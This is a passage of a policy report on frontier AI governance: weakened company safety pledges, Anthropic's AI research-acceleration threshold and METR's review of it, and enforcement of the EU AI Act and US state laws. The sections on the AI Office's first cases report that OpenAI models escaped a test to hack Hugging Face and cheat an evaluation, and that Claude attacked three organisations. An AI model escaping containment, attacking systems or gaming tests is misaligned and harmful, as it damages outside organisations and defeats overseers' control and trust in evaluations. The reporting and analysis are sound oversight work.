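In the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, grades fell for four of the eight companies that appeared in both editions and rose for one. Mistral came last although it had signed the Seoul commitments, and the institute advised it to publish a full safety framework. The grades are expert opinions on overall safety practice, which covers more than whether a company kept a particular promise. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and at least one reviewer, Stuart Russell, has publicly argued for red lines. Each of the seven reviewers chose how to weigh the indicators,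 and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. The institute's account of how companies have rewritten their pledges does not depend on the grades, and anyone can check it by comparing successive versions of a company's framework.

### How the frameworks have changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic weakened that commitment in version 3.0, in early 2026, and the Future of Life Institute has asked it to reverse the "walk-back". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

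In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it can adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. The revision also removed persuasion from the risk categories the framework tracks. OpenAI's leaders can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews whether safeguards are sufficient.

Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. This makes the framework stricter, because earlier versions could miss a dangerous system that never reached customers. But the index's reviewers could not establish which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment over senior executives' objections, and they faulted the company for weakening its pause commitments too.

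The leading frameworks have come to cover more risks over successive revisions, while promising less drastic action. Competition probably explains much of this. A company that stops alone gives up its lead, and if others continue, the danger may arrive almost as soon anyway. Making a pledge conditional on what competitors do addresses this problem, but if every company may relax its safeguards once a rival does, the least careful developer can release all the others from their promises.

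Revising thresholds can be reasonable, because companies wrote the early ones before anyone had much experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, and a poor definition can trigger costly measures against a harmless model. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects that they would probably treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when the result looks silly, since a commitment has little value if it applies only when the company agrees with it.

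Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once barred military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 all four gradually reversed these bans and sought defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A ban on military use is fairly easy to define and check, but the companies that had adopted it were free to repeal it.

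### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The most closely documented test of a voluntary threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for this risk: a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. The version in force since July 2026 defines dramatic acceleration numerically. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI, not to faster growth in computing power or other resources.

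This threshold applies to the whole company's pace of progress, while most others apply to a single model. It is also a late one, as a calculation by Cotra shows. Suppose better algorithms provide a share s of progress and growth in training compute provides the rest. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, progress doubles when algorithms improve x times as fast as before, where

(1 − s) + s × x = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s.

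If s lies between a half and two-thirds, x lies between 3 and 2.5, which matches Cotra's estimate. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra estimates that labour must increase four to nine times, and perhaps ten times once the easier discoveries have been made. So by the time progress has doubled, AI has already transformed how the laboratory works.

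Measuring the pace was difficult. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and concluded that it did not adequately support its findings. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. By August, models scored so close to the maximum on the best of Anthropic's task-based tests that the results were no longer informative.

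*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's later review of Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR training data, interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October.

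Over the same three months, Anthropic's statements moved from below the threshold to above it. The table combines the wording that Brinsa reports with the company filings quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
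| August | The private version | Best estimate just below 2, but "plausible" that the true figure is higher |
| Early November | First amendment to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

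METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

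The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the tasks' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. No test could have established exactly when Anthropic crossed its threshold, so the company had to make a judgement. The judgement it gave the public in August was firmer than its private analysis supported.

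The same uncertainty makes it hard for outsiders to challenge the company's reading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders could not have found the acceleration by watching product launches either. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone were compatible with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Only the scores of internal models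 made the lasting change clear.

Zinner notes that the second prospectus amendment and the Mythos documentation are compatible, because the amendment concerns the company's direction and the documentation concerns a single model. The policy requires only an expectation, so Anthropic applied its rule as written when it declared the threshold met. That counts in the company's favour, as does its decision to give METR access. But the declaration came five days after METR published its findings, and perhaps four months after the company had met the threshold.

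### What the delay achieved

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better security for its weights than it had at the time, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects.

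As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into better models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei argued that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His argument is about how far Anthropic would fall behind its competitors. The delay may hold back dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because pretraining is only one stage of development and Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the models they already have.

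Similar reasoning applies to the 14-day wait. Suppose the current internal model doubles the original speed of research and the new one would raise it to 2.4 times that original speed. In 14 days, the company completes research that would have taken about 11.7 days (14 × 2 / 2.4) with the new model, so the wait delays it by little more than two days per model. The main benefit of the wait is time to test a model before it is used to develop its successor, and two weeks may be enough to find some serious faults.

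Anthropic did pause, and it lost something by doing so. But the company set the new alignment and security standard itself, will decide when it has met it, and can resume training whenever it likes. Only people with inside access could confirm that pretraining had not begun.

### What holds a company to its word

Amodei believes that recruitment puts strong pressure on companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is an executive's account of his own strategy, but one recent example supports it. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access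 similar to what employees have. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to a post that Reece quotes in *Pacing the frontier* (2026).

Companies may copy embedded evaluators more readily than a pause, however, because evaluators cost much less. Staff can also put pressure on a company only if they are free to speak. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which it said undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy. Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow while preparing to sell its shares to the public.

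Investors can push a company towards either caution or speed, because a disaster and falling behind would both reduce the value of their shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as warning that the company would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz also concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down unilaterally, which the training delay a month later partly contradicts. A special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company, so they can resist shareholders who want faster progress as well as those who want more caution.

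Some laws apply even to voluntary promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A false statement that a model had passed a safety test could qualify. A company that openly amends its framework before breaking it is much harder to accuse, because it has not deceived anyone. Investors can also sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, which gave Anthropic a legal reason to word its statements about the threshold carefully. In both cases the law would punish the false statement, but the training run itself would remain lawful.

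The strongest argument for voluntary limits is that companies can set and change them quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Anthropic announced its plan for embedded evaluators in September and was working with some by November, while few legislatures could have drafted a bill in that time. The training delay took effect before Amodei published his outline for legislation. A company can also act on a risk that no law covers, and change a bad test without waiting for a vote.

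Companies can abandon limits just as quickly, as they did with pause pledges and bans on military use. Legislators have begun to make that harder by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, under US state laws and EU rules spelled out in a code of practice. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could order a halt.

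## How enforceable are the bans and duties in the EU AI Act?

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it applies directly in all 27 member states. The Act set the deadline that prompted companies to publish fuller frameworks, and it is the main test so far of red lines in binding law. Article 5 bans certain AI practices. A separate chapter places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. Different bodies enforce the bans and the duties, and the maximum fines also differ.

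The bans and duties apply to foreign companies, such as developers in California or Hangzhou, as soon as they offer a model or system on the EU market. Few large AI companies would want to give that market up. This solves much of the jurisdiction problem for governments that have no leading developer at home. But the Act does little to constrain a model that a developer outside the EU keeps for its own use.

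### The practices that Article 5 bans

Article 5 originally contained eight bans. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July 2026, added two more, one on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices because it combines the two additions. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

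| Banned practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people so that they make decisions they would not otherwise make | Only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour | The same harm test |
| Social scoring | Only if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
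| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images | No exception |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data |
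| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Allowed for certain searches and threats, with prior authorisation |
| Making realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent | Depends on the system's purpose and safeguards |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Depends on purpose and safeguards, with a defence under some national laws |

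The police ban covers only the use of a system, and the other bans cover selling, supplying or using one. None of them forbids a training run, or a capability such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human help. A company could train a social-scoring system without breaching Article 5, as long as it never sold, supplied or used it.

The European Commission's first official review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), mentions that one member state suggested a ban closer to a red line on capabilities. The ban would have covered AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing EU law, including its rules on cyberattacks, seemed to cover the risk, and marked the idea for further monitoring. Most governments consulted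 in 2025 saw no need to change the list, largely because nobody had yet enforced it. The proposed wording would also have missed the cases that caused alarm in 2026, because it depended on intent. For example, nobody had intended OpenAI's models to attack anyone when they broke into Hugging Face that July.

The exceptions affect how easily an authority can define a breach. The ban on scraping faces is the clearest, since an investigator needs to show only that a company used AI to build or expand a database of faces and collected the images indiscriminately. The ban on manipulation requires proof that the system impaired a person's ability to decide, changed their decision, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

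The rule on live facial recognition works as a licence. Police may use the technology to look for abducted or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Each country decides whether to allow these uses at all.

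### The new bans on sexual images

The two additions took effect on 2 December 2026. They prohibit a provider from offering a system intended to make the forbidden material, such as an app sold for "undressing" people in photographs. They also prohibit a provider from offering a general image generator without reasonable and adequate safeguards if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification. A person or company that uses a system breaches the bans only by using it to make such material.

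The rule for general image generators is the closest thing in Article 5 to a capability rule. The text lists a system's "capabilities" among the features that can make the result foreseeable. A legislature could use the same structure for biological weapons, and forbid the release of a model that foreseeably gives effective help with a pathogen unless safeguards reliably prevent it. That ban would be harder to enforce, because almost anyone can recognise a fake nude image, but judging whether a model's laboratory instructions would work takes specialists and possibly experiments.

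The Act exempts most open-source AI systems from its other rules, but not from the bans in Article 5. If a developer publishes a downloadable image generator with a filter that users can delete in a minute, an authority must decide whether deleting the filter counts as a "significant" modification. If it does not, the developer has probably released a banned system.

### When the bans became enforceable

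The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but sources disagree about when an authority could first punish a breach. Some give August 2025, because the Act's penalties chapter took effect then and governments had to name their national authorities by the same date. The European Commission's review gives 2 August 2026, when the rules on enforcing the bans began to apply, as does its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), issued just before that date.

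The bans are better described as enforceable from August 2026. The fines existed on paper a year earlier, but the Act's system for investigating breaches was not yet operating, and many countries had not named anyone to run it. The bans were therefore binding for eighteen months without a working enforcer. Someone harmed by a banned practice could in principle go to a national court, since EU regulations apply directly, but would have had to discover and prove the breach alone. The sexual-image bans took effect after enforcement had begun, so they had no such gap.

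### Duties on general-purpose models

The Act addresses the dangers that most concern advocates of red lines in a different part, its rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. According to the Commission's announcement, these risks include cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, models that escape human control, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving biological or nuclear material. The Act requires companies to manage these risks but sets no level of risk at which a model becomes illegal.

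The 10^25 FLOP threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, and it notes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This makes the rule harder to avoid through more efficient training, but the Commission must learn enough about a model to designate it.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, but this extra time matters less as companies replace those models.

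The Act states the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Independent experts drafted its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must write a safety framework and decide in advance what level of each systemic risk it will accept, with a margin for error. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

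This is very close to the promise that companies made in Seoul, and it has the same weakness, because each company still chooses and applies its own criteria. However, a regulator now receives the framework and can question it. The Code is voluntary, but Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company that declines to sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act does not punish a breach of the Code as such. If a signatory released a model that it had judged unacceptably risky, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risk, and the company's own assessment would be strong evidence.

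### Who enforces which rule

The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models. National authorities enforce the bans on prohibited practices for most AI systems, but the AI Office enforces them when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the bans for the EU's own institutions.

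Suppose a school discovers that pupils are using an app to make sexual images of classmates. A national authority investigates if a small company built the app on someone else's model, but the case goes to the AI Office if the app's provider also developed the model. Large AI companies therefore have a single enforcer for many of their own products, while enforcement of the bans against thousands of smaller companies depends on national authorities.

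Governments were slow to name those authorities. Each had to designate its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) found only eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. Some of the other 19 countries may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities, so the count is a rough measure of readiness. But in May the Commission reported that governments were still designating authorities, and when enforcement began it reminded them to provide adequate resources. A company that breaks a ban may therefore face an experienced investigator in one country and a newly created office in another.

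### From a first question to a fine

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which staff and a provider discuss how the provider meets its duties. If these do not settle the matter, the Office has five formal powers over general-purpose models, which the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) sets out in order of severity:

1. It can request information and documents.
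2. It can obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it.
3. It can require the provider to correct a failing or reduce a risk.
4. In serious cases, it can ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
5. It can fine the provider up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

A provider that ignores a request, gives inaccurate information or refuses access can be fined for that alone. This gives the Office some leverage even when it cannot yet prove that a model is dangerous.

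For the example company with a yearly turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 1.4 billion for a banned practice and 600 million for breaking the duties on models. The Act thus allows a much larger fine for reading employees' emotions than for failing to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company gains 500 million by neglecting the duties on models, the chance of detection and punishment must exceed 83% for the maximum fine to deter it. If it gains 1 billion, even certain punishment would not deter it, because the gain exceeds the maximum fine.

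Withdrawal from the market is a far stronger sanction than a fine. If the company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a year without EU sales would cost it 4 billion in revenue, nearly seven times the maximum fine. Withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that had built products on its models. The Commission would find it hard to impose such a loss over a disputed risk, and companies know this. An order limited to one model or one dangerous function would be easier to defend.

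For small and medium-sized businesses, the fine for a banned practice is capped at 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, whichever is *lower*. A company with a turnover of 2 million euros a year from an app for faking nude images therefore risks a fine of at most 140,000 euros. An order to take the app down would matter more, if the authority could find the operators before they reopened under another name.

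### The AI Office's first cases

The Office's formal powers began on 2 August 2026, soon after the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

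The case began when OpenAI itself notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, a Euractiv report indicates. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems fits such events poorly. It covers death or serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A model that breaks into a company's servers to steal test answers may cause none of these.

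The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. In the new requests, the Office asked companies to show that they had prepared their documents and chosen a way to comply, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

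OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the Office documents about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The German news agency dpa-AFX covered the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The same day, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who can alert the Office to systemic risks. The panel discussed loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement.

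The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission was asking for much more than a company's published framework would reveal.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Five months after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings over it.

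It also had not fined either company. Several websites with machine-written articles describe fines under the Act, but no official announcement supports these claims. Fines by national authorities for banned practices are harder to rule out, because each country handles its own cases and reports its fines to the Commission only once a year. But these authorities gained their enforcement role only in August 2026, and few investigations of this kind finish within four months.

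### The exemption for research and testing

The AI Office may have no power over the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which both companies' models escaped during tests. Lawyers told reporters in October that the incidents might fall under Article 2(8), which exempts work before release from the Act.

The Commission could reply in several ways. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this argument, a company with a model on the European market must keep assessing the risks of its technology, and poor containment in the laboratory is evidence that it did so badly. The Code of Practice supports this reading because signatories agree to assess risks during development as well, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the law.

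The Commission could also examine when each model went on sale, because the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the model escaped, the exemption would not obviously cover tests done after the release. It would more clearly cover tests of a model the company had never released.

The third argument, probably the weakest, is that the attack counts as testing "in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover, because it hit another company's servers. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This suggests a planned trial of something like a medical device or a delivery robot, and OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face.

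Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports the Commission's public position that the existing law is sufficient, as stated by Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology. If the Commission fines a company under that law, the company can appeal to the EU's courts, which would decide how far the exemption extends. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the two companies' cases as the first test of enforcement. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Act cannot punish any developer that loses control of an unreleased model, even when the model harms a European company. Other laws, such as those against computer misuse, might still apply.

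There is good reason for the exemption, since researchers need to study dangerous behaviour and a small laboratory should not need a legal department before it trains an experimental model. But the exemption seems to be based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders only when a company releases it. That assumption does not hold for an agent that can break out of its test environment, or for automated AI research, which takes place inside the company.

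### How far the Act relies on companies' own word

The AI Office depends heavily on what companies report. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain sent an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' "self-declarations". A provider reports how much compute it used, runs or commissions its own evaluations, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these claims and to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

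After the summer's incidents, Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, also complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). According to *New York Times* reporting summarised there, fears about competitiveness and shortages of staff and money had slowed the Act's implementation.

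Defenders of the Act can reply that self-declaration is normal in regulation. Tax authorities also start from what people declare, and this works tolerably because they can demand records and punish lies. The AI Office now has similar powers, which is a real advance on the voluntary commitments. Employees of AI companies can report suspected breaches to it through a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can report its provider. The Office has had its powers only since August, and it moved to formal requests when the companies' voluntary answers fell short.

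This reply is persuasive about the law but less so about the Office's ability to use it. Stan's article put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a slightly higher figure from a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen, who said the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. The two sources may have counted differently or at different times. Either way, the unit is small to supervise every leading developer in the world. METR needed eleven weeks and extensive cooperation to answer essentially one question, whether Anthropic's research was accelerating.

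The Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. The EU's cybersecurity agency also advises the Office, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model. Before August the Commission depended on offers like this one, but it can now demand access.

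The Office had not publicly used that power by early December 2026. All its known formal actions were requests for information, the mildest of its five powers. The evidence so far shows that the Office can make companies answer questions, but not whether it can tell when an answer is wrong.

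## What can be enforced under US and Chinese law?

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so these two governments can enforce rules directly against the developers, while the EU relies mainly on controlling access to its market. As of December 2026, neither country had a law against building dangerous AI as such. In the United States, the only rules written specifically for frontier developers come from three states. China checks public AI services before launch, mostly for forbidden content.

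### What the three state laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and put most duties on "large" developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

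The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
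| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Who can sue for fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

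All three laws centre on a published framework. Under the New York text, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it handles ten matters. These include the thresholds it uses to identify models that could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards it applies, its protection of model weights, and the risks of using models internally. A catastrophe means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework.

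None of the ten items specifies where a company must set a threshold or when it must stop. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If its next model is about to cross a threshold, it can raise the threshold, explain why, and release the model lawfully. However, it cannot ignore its published framework or make misleading statements about following it. The laws therefore make companies' voluntary limits legally binding, but only in their current version.

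In support of this approach, Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, that governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and exposing the public to serious harm if they act late. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. Later laws can then use what the state learns. The checking is the weak part so far. An August 2025 draft of SB 53, outlined in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), contained a section on independent audits, but the enacted law does not require them.

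Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state law's framework requirements, and to keep each report for the life of the model plus five years. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company with an undemanding framework could still pass.

Unlike the EU AI Act, which exempts research and testing before release, the state laws require developers to manage the risks of internal use. New York also requires them to send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the compute threshold, so the laws can apply to a company without covering some of its best models.

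Employees could fill some of the gaps. SB 53 forbids retaliation against those who report catastrophic risks, and lets them sue and recover legal fees if it happens, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow scope to late amendments.

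New York has also created a registration system. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Registration differs from a safety licence because the Act gives the office no power to refuse it on the ground that a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day.

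### How much a breach would cost

The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act is $1 million. For the example company, taking its yearly turnover as $20 billion, that is 0.005% of turnover, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to 600 million euros for breaching its duties on general-purpose models. New York's fines would reach $600 million only after about 200 violations, and the Act does not define how a court should count them.

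A fine that small would not deter even a minor shortcut. If a new model would raise the company's revenue by 2%, delaying its release by one day to finish a promised risk assessment would cost about $1.1 million in sales, slightly more than the fine for skipping the assessment. Companies do have other reasons to comply, since a lawsuit can expose internal documents and alarm investors.

### The ban that New York removed

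The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled through weapons of mass destruction or through criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's legislature had passed a similar rule a year earlier in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

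Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they repealed and replaced the whole article. Much of the new text came from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The new article omits the ban on release, which nobody ever enforced.

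Hochul had a point, since a developer could not have known in advance what level of risk a judge would find unreasonable. But courts regularly apply standards of reasonableness in negligence cases, and they could have defined this one case by case, as they did with the Sherman Act. Timing was a bigger problem. Developers did not need approval before a release, so the Attorney General would have had to learn of the danger beforehand and persuade a judge quickly. The breach would have been easier to prove after a disaster, but by then the ban would have failed to prevent it.

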